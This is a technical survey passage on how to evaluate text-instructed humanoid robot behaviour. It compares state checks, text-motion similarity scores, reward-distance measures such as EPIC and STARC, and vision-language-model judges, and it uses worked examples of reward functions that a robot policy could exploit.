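Once written, the programs take little effort to run, but they can only check outcomes that leave a detectable trace. Human ratings take more effort but cover more kinds of task. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on both the automatic and the human evaluations. The agent had also trained on tasks that programs scored, but if it had only learned to trigger such programs, its human ratings would probably have improved less. The two evaluations used different tasks, so we can't tell from this result how often a program and a person would disagree about the same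 attempt.

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluate every attempt with both a rule-based program and a language model. Their agent directs a humanoid through simulated indoor spaces such as a car showroom, where a simulated visitor asks to be taken to two or three places and may interrupt on the way. The program uses the recorded state to check whether the humanoid reached the right places in the right order, performed the required actions and ended in the right location. The language model separately judges whether the humanoid's replies were relevant, clear and true to what had happened. An attempt counts as a joint success only if it passes both checks.

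Chen and colleagues tried two models as the agent's planner. With one of them, the agent passed the state check in 92.1% of the 164 cases and the language model's check in 91.5%, but it passed both in only 84.8%.

| | Passed the judge | Failed the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the state check** | 139 | 12 |
| **Failed the state check** | 11 | 2 |

Almost all of the failures showed up in only one of the two checks. The judge alone would have passed 11 attempts in which the humanoid did not complete the physical task, and the state check alone would have passed 12 in which it got to the right places but served the visitor badly. With a simpler agent, ReAct, 20 attempts passed the state check but failed the judge and only one did the reverse, so the state check added very little for that agent. How much a second check adds therefore depends on the system being tested, and evaluators can't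 know this before running both.

The judge in *HODAgent* assesses the conversation, so the joint verdict doesn't cover how the agent moves. To evaluate "walk cheerfully", the second verdict would have to come from someone or something that watches the body. The evaluation could easily keep its two parts, with a state check for walking and staying upright and a separate judgement of style.

On a real G1, Chen and colleagues no longer had a simulator's complete record and relied on video, audio and the robot's own sensors. To pass a trial, the robot had to do what was requested, such as turn in the right direction. The controller's confirmation that it had received a command did not count. The robot passed 92% of trials that tested a single ability, 72% of those that combined several, and 63.3% of complete tasks. Finding a person by the colour of their clothes and giving them a high five worked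 in 5 of 10 trials. These rates are far below *TEXEDO*'s 30 out of 30, but achieving a requested outcome is much harder than finishing a given motion without falling, which is what *TEXEDO* tested.

### When a state test is the best evidence

A state test is the best available evidence when the goal refers to something physical, such as a speed, a distance, a contact or a duration. For goals like "run forward as fast as possible" and "stand on one leg for ten seconds", a viewer can add little beyond confirming that the humanoid isn't exploiting a gap in the test. State is also the only good source for quantities a video can't show, such as joint torque.

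For other goals, failing a state test is stronger evidence than passing one. If neither knee ever comes within half a metre of the floor, the humanoid didn't kneel, but if both knees are down, it may be kneeling or sitting. An evaluator can therefore write tests only for what the goal clearly requires, run them on every rollout, and ask people to judge the ones that pass. This saves most of the viewing time if most rollouts fail the tests.

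Before using a state test, the evaluator should run it on some postures that ought to fail. For the kneeling test, posing the simulated body in a long sit would take a few minutes and would show that the test wrongly accepts that posture.

For "walks cheerfully", the joint angles contain whatever makes the walk look cheerful, but nobody has a formula for recognising it. A program would have to learn to do so from recordings of people labelled with descriptions in words.

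## Do text-motion similarity scores show that the goal was met?

Researchers who generate animations from text already score motions with programs that learn from captioned recordings. Chuan Guo and colleagues published the standard set of scores in 2022, together with HumanML3D, a dataset of captioned human movements. *From Diffusion to Flow* (2026) still uses these scores to compare motion generators, and *OMG* (2026) applies them to motions generated for the Unitree G1. The scores require neither a rater nor a hand-written rule, so they would suit goals like "walks cheerfully" well if they agreed with what people see.

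### How the scores work

All of the scores depend on a pair of encoders like CLIP's, except that one takes in a movement instead of an image. They turn a caption into a vector $t$ and a movement into a vector $m$. For *TEXEDO*, Cao and colleagues trained such encoders on movements of the G1 itself. They used batches of captions with their movements, and minimised

$$\operatorname{average}_{\text{matching pairs}}\left(d^2\right)+\operatorname{average}_{\text{all other pairs}}\left(\max(0,\,2-d)^2\right)$$

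Here $d$ is the distance between the vectors of a caption and a movement. The left term pulls each movement towards its own caption. The right term pushes it away from every other caption in the batch until $d$ is at least 2.

Two of the standard scores come directly from these distances. For $N$ generated motions,

$$\text{matching distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert m_i-t_i\rVert \qquad \text{R-precision@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}_i\le K\right]$$

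The matching distance is the average distance between a motion and its prompt, so lower is better. For R-precision, a program sorts 32 captions by their distance from the motion, and $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct caption. The motion counts as a success if the correct caption is among the first $K$. Researchers usually report $K=1$, 2 and 3. Guessing would succeed 3.1% of the time at $K=1$.

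### Ranking one caption among 32

Suppose the prompt is "a person kneels on both knees", but the humanoid goes down on one knee. The distances here are invented.

| Caption | Distance from the motion |
|---|---|
| a person kneels on both knees (the prompt) | 1.1 |
| a person sits down on the floor | 1.6 |
| a man crouches to pick something up | 1.9 |
| the other 29 captions | 2.0 or more |

The motion passes because the prompt ranks first, even though the humanoid has the wrong number of knees on the floor. It would have failed at $K=1$ if the list had included "a person goes down on one knee" at a distance of 0.7.

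Such a close competitor is unlikely to appear, because the other 31 captions are usually unrelated ones chosen at random, as *HMVLM* (2025) specifies. If one caption in a thousand describes the motion better than the prompt does, there is a 97% chance ($0.999^{31}$) that none of the 31 does.

Failing the test isn't strong evidence that the goal was missed, either. A correct motion can fail because another caption in the list also describes it, or because the encoders are imprecise. *DiMo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results in which almost half of the real recordings in HumanML3D fail at $K=1$ with their own captions.

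A harder test would choose the wrong captions deliberately. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation*, do this in their MBench benchmark, where a VLM describes the motion and then picks one of ten labels. Some of the nine wrong labels are very close in meaning to the right one, some moderately close and some distant. MoMask, which Memmesheimer and Behnke used for the G1, has a top-three R-precision of 0.807 on HumanML3D, above the 0.797 of real recordings, while an older generator, MDM, reaches only 0.611. On MBench's label test, MDM does better, scoring 0.42 to MoMask's 0.38. MBench also uses different prompts, so the harder labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

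Choosing captions at random also makes it easy for encoders to miss differences between left and right, or in order or repetition. "Raises the left hand" and "raises the right hand" will rarely appear in the same test list or training batch, so the encoders get little training or testing in telling them apart. An evaluator could check for this by mirroring a motion, swapping its two halves or repeating a step, and measuring whether its distance from the original caption grows.

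### FID and diversity describe whole collections

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the vectors of all the generated motions with those of real recordings:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average vectors of the real and generated motions, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, which describe how the vectors spread around those averages. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each vector were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A low FID means the generated collection resembles the real one overall.

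FID doesn't use the captions, so a generator that produced perfect motions but gave every one to the wrong prompt would score as well as one that matched them all correctly. FID can also be poor when the goal was met. A policy that kneels perfectly in 100 rollouts would get a poor FID against a varied set of recordings, because it does only one thing.

Diversity is the average distance between pairs of generated motions, and *LUMA* (2025) computes it from 300 random pairs. The aim is usually to match the diversity of real recordings, which is 9.503 on HumanML3D. A higher value can come from erratic motions, and for a single instruction it may only mean that some rollouts did something other than what was asked.

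### Agreement with human ratings

In *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared these scores with human judgement. They rendered motions from four generators and real recordings from HumanML3D as figures in a realistic room. Three paid raters scored each motion from 0 to 4 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the prompt, and 1,400 motions received complete ratings.

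They then computed two kinds of correlation, one across the five sources, using each source's average score and average rating, and one across individual motions. The table gives the results for faithfulness. For FID and the two distance measures, a correlation close to −1 is best.

| Score | Across the five sources | Across single motions |
|---|---|---|
| R-precision | 0.816 | 0.036 |
| FID | −0.714 | cannot be computed |
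| Matching distance | −0.212 | 0.025 |
| Error in pelvis variation | −0.926 | −0.013 |
| MoBERT | 0.991 | 0.488 |

R-precision ranks the five sources fairly well, but with so few sources, two unrelated measures would correlate this strongly about 9% of the time. Across single motions, the correlation is practically zero, partly because a single motion can only pass or fail on R-precision, which fits poorly with a graded rating. The matching distance doesn't have that limitation but does no better.

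The correlation across single motions is the relevant one for deciding whether a humanoid did what a given sentence meant. Rankings of generators use scores averaged over many prompts, so errors on individual motions can cancel out.

The pelvis measure also shows that ranking sources well proves little. It compares how much the pelvis position varies in the generated motion and in the reference recording, without using the text, yet it ranked the five sources better than R-precision did.

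Voas and colleagues' own metric, MoBERT, did much better on single motions. It processes the caption and the movement in one network, instead of reducing each to a vector first, and was trained to predict whether the two belong together. Fitting its output to some of the human ratings raised its correlation with the ratings to 0.624 on held-out motions. That is useful, but it explains only about 39% of the variation in the ratings. MoBERT was also trained only on HumanML3D, so it may do worse on unusual instructions.

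Generators have improved since then, and R-precision is now unreliable even for ranking them. Zhang and colleagues showed people the prompt and two or three motions in random order, without naming the methods, and asked which motion fitted the text best.

| Source | First-place R-precision | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.002 |
| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.208 |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.047 |
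| MotionGPT | 0.492 | 0.232 |

R-precision ranks MotionGPT-3 above both DiMo and the real recordings, but people disagreed. They preferred the real recording to MotionGPT-3's motion in 74% of 200 comparisons, and to DiMo's in 60% of another 200. When they chose among three generators for 1,060 prompts, they picked DiMo 39.6% of the time, MotionGPT-3 32.8% and MotionGPT 27.6%. R-precision does correctly rank MotionGPT last of the three. Zhang and colleagues think the encoders favour motions similar to those they were trained on. This could also explain the suspicious gain that *MotionRFT* reported.

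FID happens to rank all four sources in the same order as people did. It can do so because these generators all base their motions on their prompts, so the more realistic collection is often the more faithful one too. If a generator ignored its prompts, its motions could be realistic without being faithful.

### Features that a viewer never sees

*Rethinking Diffusion for Text-Driven Human Motion Generation* (Meng, Xie et al., 2024) identifies another reason why the scores can differ from viewers' judgements. The standard HumanML3D format describes each frame with 263 numbers, and the standard encoder uses all of them, but only 67 determine the animation that people watch. The others hold joint rotations, speeds and foot contacts, which are largely redundant.

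Meng and colleagues tested how much each group matters by replacing one group at a time with random noise in real recordings. With noise in the visible numbers, the animation would have been meaningless, yet the right caption still ranked first for 26.4% of the motions, more than eight times the rate for guessing. With noise only in the hidden numbers, the animation was unchanged, but the right caption ranked first for only 15.4% of the motions.

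This can distort comparisons between generators. When Meng and colleagues retrained the encoders on only the visible numbers, the ratio of MDM's FID to T2M-GPT's fell from about four to about one and a half.

The problem is probably smaller for rollouts from a physics engine, because a program can compute all of these numbers from the same movement, which keeps them consistent. *OMG* avoids the problem by giving its encoder only the positions of the G1's body parts. But it scores the motions its generator produces, and a robot might still fall while trying to follow them.

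### What a retrieval check can prove

Before using a similarity score, researchers can check whether it depends on how well the words match the movement. Cao and colleagues did this for *TEXEDO* with 9,116 held-out prompts. The right caption ranked first for 74.7% of the motions. When they shuffled the motions so that the captions no longer matched, the rate fell to 1.4%.

The shuffled result shows that the encoders don't simply give certain captions high scores whatever the movement, since shuffling would then have changed little. But shuffling usually swaps a movement for a completely different one, such as a punch for a walk, so the result can't show whether the score is sensitive to small errors.

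The 74.7% doesn't show this either. Imagine encoders that can tell apart only $k$ equally common kinds of movement and choose at random among captions of the same kind. With 32 captions, the right one would rank first with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-1/k)^{32}}{32/k}$$

For $k=50$, this is 74.4%. Encoders that could recognise kneeling and waving, but not whether someone kneels on one knee or both or which hand they wave, could therefore score almost the same on the check. *TEXEDO*'s encoders may well be able to make these distinctions, but a check with randomly chosen captions can't prove it.

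Using the score for a practical task and grading the result independently gives more convincing evidence. When Cao and colleagues used it to choose among 32 motions, the average rating from separate VLM judges rose by about 0.4 points out of 10. So the score carries information about the prompt, although the gain is modest. On the unfamiliar prompts, their full selection rule raised the rating by about 0.3 points.

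### Grading a policy with the score that trained it

Independent grading matters even more when a policy has trained on the score. *AnySkill* (2024) trained a simulated humanoid using a VLM's image-text similarity as the only reward. *GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a CLIP reward with reward code written by a language model. To avoid rendering every frame, it uses a small network to predict the vector that CLIP would give for each pose. The language model rewrites its code when the similarity keeps falling.

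Some studies train the agent with a reward based on CLIP similarity, then use CLIP similarity as one of their evaluation scores. This is circular, because the evaluation repeats any mistakes in the reward. Training a network to predict CLIP's vectors from the pose doesn't solve this, because the network learns to reproduce CLIP's mistakes too.

CLIP similarity can also miss the order of movements, even when the agent wasn't trained on it. CLIP scores each frame separately, so averaging the scores gives a video of "kneel, then stand up" the same result when it is played backwards.

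Cui and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate how well each motion completed its instruction, from 0 to 10. The five instructions included "conduct the orchestra" and "position body in a shape of C".

| Method | Uses image-text similarity to produce the motion? | CLIP similarity | Human rating of task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | no | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| AvatarCLIP | yes | 22.1 | 1.6 |
| MoMask | no | 22.4 | 3.6 |
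| MotionGPT | no | 23.1 | 5.2 |
| *AnySkill* | yes | 23.9 | 6.1 |
| *GROVE* | yes | 29.0 | 7.9 |

The human ratings support *GROVE*'s first place without relying on CLIP. They also show that CLIP similarity can mislead, because AvatarCLIP scores higher than TMR on similarity but people rated it far lower. The correlation between CLIP similarity and human ratings is 0.77 across all six methods, but it drops to 0.43 without *GROVE*. The comparison uses only five instructions, and several lie outside the training data of MoMask and MotionGPT.

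The versions of *GROVE* with parts removed show more clearly what training on similarity does. A policy trained only on fixed reward code had a similarity of 23.0 and a human rating of 6.62. One trained only on CLIP similarity had a higher similarity, 23.9, but a lower human rating, 6.11. Letting the system use similarity to decide when to rewrite the code raised the code-only version's similarity to 24.1 but its human rating only to 6.65. Judged by CLIP scores alone, both changes would have counted as improvements.

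People also rated a humanoid that was told to bow. It scored 6.3 with *GROVE*, 3.5 with Rocamonde and colleagues' CLIP method using improved colours, and 1.7 with the same method using the original colours. These ratings don't depend on CLIP, and they agree with the earlier finding that colours greatly affect a CLIP reward.

The same problem can arise when the evaluation model is merely similar to the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tried fine-tuning *DiMo* with a reward from encoders trained in a similar way to the standard evaluation encoders. This gave the best FID, 0.041, compared with 0.047 for a reward based on *DiMo*'s own captions of its motions and 0.050 without fine-tuning. They kept the caption-based reward for their main version because the encoder-based reward blurred the line between training and evaluation. Top-1 R-precision stayed at about 0.53 in all three cases, so there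 is little sign that the similar encoders inflated it. A blind comparison of the two fine-tuned versions would show whether people see any benefit from the lower FID.

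## Can a reward function be checked before anything is trained on it?

Researchers can test a reward without training a policy. To test a reward for kneeling, for example, they collect pictures of the humanoid in many states, and a person labels each one as kneeling or not. They then compute the reward for every picture and check whether the kneeling states score higher. They can reuse the same labels for any number of kneeling rewards, whereas each new policy needs millions of training steps and a new set of videos to rate.

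*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two more reasons not to judge a reward only by the policies trained on it. A sound reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails, and a flawed reward can still produce the right behaviour during training. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, and the error goes unnoticed until A becomes unreachable in a changed environment and the policy goes to C instead of B.

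### How EPIC distance works

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which expresses how far two reward functions differ as a number from 0 to 1. It has to ignore differences that can't affect which policy is best, and the main difficulty is a kind of bonus called potential shaping. A designer gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as how close the knees are to the floor, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, nearly all of these bonuses cancel:

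$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The policy doesn't choose the starting state $s_0$, so it can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$. The other term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks towards zero as the rollout gets longer. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 steps, it is 0.6% of $\Phi(s_T)$. So the bonus may speed up learning but leaves the best policy essentially unchanged.

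To remove any such bonus, EPIC replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-\bar R(s)+\gamma\,\bar R(s')-\gamma\,\bar R$$

Here $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward for moving from state $x$ to a random state by a random action, and $\bar R$ is the average of $\bar R(x)$ over random states $x$. If $R$ contains a bonus, the bonus contributes $-\Phi(s)$ to $R(s,a,s')$ and $+\Phi(s)$ to $-\bar R(s)$, so the two cancel. The $\Phi(s')$ terms cancel in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

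EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Doubling one of the rewards doesn't change the correlation, so scale has no effect either. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

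### The kneeling test

A CLIP reward depends only on the picture of the state that the humanoid reaches, and so does a label that is 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. This makes the standard version very simple. The two terms with $\gamma$ cancel, and what remains is $R(s')-\bar R$, the reward minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so $\rho$ is just the correlation between the CLIP scores and the labels:

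$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Here $p$ is the share of kneeling states in the sample, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average CLIP scores of the kneeling and other states, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. The distance is small when the two averages are far apart compared with the overall spread. (Rocamonde and colleagues state this result with integrals that leave out the division by the size of each group, but their proof uses averages, as here.)

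Rocamonde and colleagues built their test set from the training run in which the largest CLIP model had given the highest reward. They recorded rollouts from every checkpoint of that run and pooled the images from all time steps. One of the researchers labelled each image using the written condition for kneeling. They then computed the distance between these labels and the rewards from each of four CLIP models.

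The distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The success rate at kneeling, measured over only two seeds, jumped from 0% to 100% between the third model and the largest. The distance therefore ranked the best model first but did not show at what model size success would begin, and Rocamonde and colleagues say that the exact point is hard to predict.

Lindner and colleagues call the distance "pretty predictive empirically". That seems too strong for the model-size experiment, which covered only kneeling. A random ranking of the four models would put the largest first one time in four, and parameter count would have predicted the result just as well.

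The test may also make the smaller models look better than they are, because its images show poses reached by a policy trained on the largest model's reward. Training on a smaller model's reward might lead to quite different poses, which the test set may not include. Such poses probably exist, since Lindner and colleagues saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking in early experiments with smaller models.

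Collecting the images this way also requires an already trained policy. A check done before any training would need images from another source, such as recorded human motion replayed on the simulated body, random movements, or poses set by hand.

### A better distance without better behaviour

Rocamonde and colleagues also used the distance to study the neutral second sentence, "a humanoid robot", which should make features unrelated to the goal count less. They call this method goal-baseline regularisation. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the vector for the picture and $\mathbf{g}$ the vector for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through the vectors for the two sentences. The reward is

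$$R=1-\tfrac12\left\lVert\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2=1-\tfrac12\left(u^2+(1-\alpha)^2v^2\right)$$

where $u$ is the part of the gap between picture and goal that runs along the line, and $v$ is the part perpendicular to it. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary CLIP reward. With $\alpha=0.5$ the perpendicular part counts a quarter as much, and with $\alpha=1$ it doesn't count.

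On the kneeling images, regularisation brought the reward closer to the labels for all four models, especially the small ones. But the policy trained with the largest model already knelt in every rollout without regularisation ($\alpha=0$), so its success rate couldn't improve. On the three tasks where success had been below 100%, the results at $\alpha=0.2$ were about the same as without regularisation, and those at 0.4 and 0.6 were worse.

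Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that the method may help small models more, or that the gain in the reward was too small to affect behaviour visibly. Both explanations are plausible, but the line may also leave out information that matters for these tasks. If CLIP's vector for "standing up, with its arms crossed" differs from the one for "a humanoid robot" mainly because of the standing, the projection would discard some of the little information CLIP has about the arms. The published distances are for kneeling only, so they don't show whether this happens. Computing the distance on labelled images of crossed arms would be a good first step.

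More fundamentally, a better distance does not guarantee better behaviour, because the correlation reflects how the reward treats all the states in the sample, while training pushes the policy towards the few that score highest.

### One wrong state at the top

In a sample of 100 states, a reward function might give 0.30 to each of the 50 kneeling states and 0.20 to 49 of the others. It might then give 0.35 to the last state, a crouch that looks like kneeling from the camera's position.

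The kneeling states average 0.30 and the others 0.203, with an overall standard deviation of 0.0507. Half of the states are goals, so

$$\rho=\frac{0.5}{0.0507}\times(0.30-0.203)\approx0.96,\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{1-0.96}{2}}\approx0.15$$

The reward is excellent by this measure, but if the humanoid can reach any of these states and stay there, the best policy for this reward crouches forever and never kneels. With $\gamma=0.95$, staying in the crouch earns a total of 0.35/0.05 = 7, while staying in a kneeling pose earns 0.30/0.05 = 6.

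A second reward function scores every non-kneeling state 0.20, 49 kneeling states 0.30 and one kneeling state 0.15. It is a mirror image of the first, so the correlation and the distance are the same. This time the best policy kneels, because the only error is one undervalued kneeling pose, which the policy can avoid.

The two cases have the same correlation, but the best policy always kneels in one and never kneels in the other. Rocamonde and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the quality of the best policy for a CLIP reward depends entirely on this correlation. A positive correlation guarantees only that kneeling states score higher on average than the others.

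The example assumes that the humanoid can hold the crouch. If the highest-scoring state occurred mid-fall, the humanoid could only pass through it, and kneeling might still earn more in total. So whether a wrong score does damage also depends on the physics, which labelled pictures contain no information about.

The correlation also treats missed successes and false successes alike, although they affect training differently. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, a 2019 paper on learning from images, describes an experiment that deliberately corrupted a correct reward. Missed successes did fairly little harm to learning, but results got sharply worse as the rate of false successes rose. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that agents did worse with an instruction-based reward containing false successes than with no such reward.

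### Which states are in the sample

The distance also depends on how often each state appears in the sample. The table uses the same reward function as the first example and varies only how many of the 50 non-kneeling pictures show the crouch.

| Pictures of the crouch | Correlation | EPIC distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | crouches |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.15 | crouches |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.43 | crouches |

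Without the crouch, the test gives a perfect result for a reward that leads to complete failure.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this flaw, called Mirage, to see whether it would defeat their own measure. In their task, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward on three samples of movement:

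- 0.017 on random movements
- 0.00005 on the movements of an expert, who goes straight to the goal
- 0.397 on a mixture of the two

Training on Mirage gave a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. Training on a reward learned from labels gave −5.5, yet on random movements that reward's distance from the true reward was 0.036, about twice Mirage's. Someone who had sampled only random movements would have picked Mirage, the wrong reward. The mixture of expert and random movements worked because the expert got past the wall and the random movements then strayed from the path.

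They also prove a guarantee. If $R_A$ is the true reward, the true reward lost by using the best policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant $K$ measures how much more often some transition occurs under an optimal policy than in the sample. In the crouching example, the optimal policy is always in a state that makes up 1% of the sample, so $K$ is at least 100. At a distance of 0.15, the guarantee then allows a loss of more than 3,000. No policy can lose more than 20, so the theorem, though correct, rules out nothing at that distance. The distance would have to be below about 0.0009 to rule out complete failure.

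For kneeling, the sample should include poses that might get a policy a high reward, such as crouches, long sits, kneeling on one knee and the middle of a fall. An evaluator can also sort the pictures by reward and look at the top few dozen, which would reveal the crouch if the sample contains it. A short search for poses with even higher rewards would help find those missing from the sample.

### Distances that take the physics into account

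Because EPIC combines states at random, it may evaluate a reward function on a jump between states that is physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward function learned from real movement can return almost any value for such a jump. The paper's measure, DARD, instead draws the next states from a model of the physics.

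On Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, EPIC and DARD ranked two learned reward models differently. Training on the model learned from preferences led to a return of 32.8, while training on the one learned from reward labels led to 82.3. On random movements, EPIC put the worse model slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the better model). DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one).

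A CLIP reward doesn't have this problem, because it scores one picture at a time, not a jump between states. DARD could make the kneeling test worse. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, DARD's standard version simplifies to the reward of that state minus the average reward of the states that were reachable in one step. A humanoid hardly moves in a step of a fiftieth of a second, so this difference is nearly always close to zero and is largely noise. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against using DARD where time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly.

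Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and described a whole family of distances. The version they tested most starts from

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy, for example one that acts at random, can expect from state $s$, and $S'$ is a next state that the physics allows. This measures how much better an action is than what the fixed policy would normally achieve. The method then divides by the overall size of the result, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

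When a proxy reward ranks two policies in the wrong order, choosing the one it ranks higher loses some true reward, which can be measured as a share of the range between the worst and best policies. This loss is at most a constant $U$ times the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. If the distance is large, the loss is also large for some pair of policies. EPIC provides neither guarantee when the loss is measured this way.

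In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments with 32 states, STARC's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Humanoid control is much harder than these environments. On Reacher, which has continuous movements, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90 instead of 0, because sampling noise adds up. The estimates still ranked four rewards as expected, so an evaluator could use STARC to compare rewards but not to judge a single reward by its distance alone.

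STARC doesn't solve the crouching example either. If the humanoid could move between any two of the 100 states in one step, this version would give 0.30, twice the EPIC distance, for both the harmful error and its harmless mirror image. The guarantee still holds, but only because $U$ can be large enough to allow for a total loss at a distance of 0.30. The distances match because STARC covers every pair of policies, including poor ones that training would soon replace.

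All these measures also need enough data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that EPIC and DARD become unstable when the sample covers only a small part of the possible transitions, and proposes a more stable variant. For a humanoid with dozens of joints, the sample will always cover only a small part of them.

### Tests on whole rollouts

A reward for walking has to be tested on whole rollouts rather than labelled pictures, because no single state counts as having walked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does this by having a person rank some rollouts and comparing that ranking with the ranking by total reward. Kendall's tau measures the agreement, from −1 if the two rankings disagree on every pair to 1 if they agree on every pair. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people used this number while writing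 rewards by hand. It helped, but they still went through about 40 versions.

Recent tests of VLM rewards also use whole rollouts, mostly of robot arms. *RoboReward* provides the best evidence that such tests predict training results. Its reward models score a video from 1 to 5 for progress, and the test measures their average error on videos they haven't seen. Across several reward models and three simulated arm tasks, accuracy on the test correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with those models. But the policies had already learned from demonstrations, so they started close to the right behaviour. A humanoid that learns to kneel from scratch passes through many stranger states, so this kind of test may predict its success less well.

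A test also needs failures, and most robot recordings show successes. *RoboReward* creates failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction, or by cutting the video off early. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. A test with only correct pairs of video and instruction would have missed this flaw, because the robot also moves when it succeeds.

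If the test set includes failures, an evaluator can report separately on two kinds of error, accepting failed rollouts and rejecting successful ones. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) does this for two reward models, using about 10,000 labelled rollouts for each of four groups of robot-arm tasks. It reports precision, the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful rollouts that the model accepted. Both models did poorly on one group, where training also brought the smallest gains. For the crouching problem, precision is more useful than recall, especially among the rollouts with the highest rewards.

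A reward that passes all of these tests may still fail when the goal is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the videos fixed and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. When they turned descriptions of an action into descriptions of its result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave 30% of the videos a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Among three Qwen models, the rate was 25.7% for the smallest, 19.3% for the middle one and 25.7% for the largest. A small model trained specifically to score robot videos had a much lower rate of 8.6%.

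This test is especially easy to run on a CLIP reward, because only the vector for the sentence changes. In a few seconds, an evaluator could compute the distance to the same kneeling labels for "a humanoid robot kneeling", "a robot on its knees" and a dozen other wordings. If the distances vary widely, a good result for the original sentence may reflect its wording more than CLIP's ability to recognise kneeling.

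## Can a vision-language model replace the human judge?

Some researchers now replace human raters with a VLM judge, which receives frames from a finished rollout and the text goal, then returns a score or picks the better of two videos. The evidence so far supports using such a judge to compare methods on simple actions. There is much less evidence for trusting its judgment of a single rollout, especially when the instruction concerns particular body parts.

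### From trained detectors to general models

Early judges needed special training. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo to answer whether an agent had completed a task. They tested it in a simulated household, with a real robot arm, and on videos filmed by people wearing cameras. Such a detector can learn what counts as success from labelled examples, but a very different task may need new labels.

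With a general model, an evaluator only has to write a prompt and attach some frames. The prompt then has to serve as the written success condition. If it doesn't say whether one knee is enough for kneeling, the model will apply its own standard, and the evaluator may never find out what that standard was.

### Picking the better of two videos

Sikchi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare RLZero's policies with baseline policies trained on a CLIP-like reward, using 25 text goals such as "lunges" and "headstand". Each method was compared with the baseline 125 times, with five seeds per goal. RLZero won 104 comparisons (83.2%), and GenRL, which trains a new policy for every sentence, won 96 (76.8%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five.

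As with human choices between two videos, a win means only that the policy did better than the baseline. This matters most for the three-dimensional humanoid, which imitated seven video clips. GPT-4o compared the results with the original clip instead of a sentence. RLZero won all 35 comparisons, but on four of the seven clips the baseline had scored close to zero on a separate measure of imitation.

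The judge received every eighth frame, up to 64, which covered at most the first 512 of an episode's 1,000 steps. It couldn't detect a fall after step 512.

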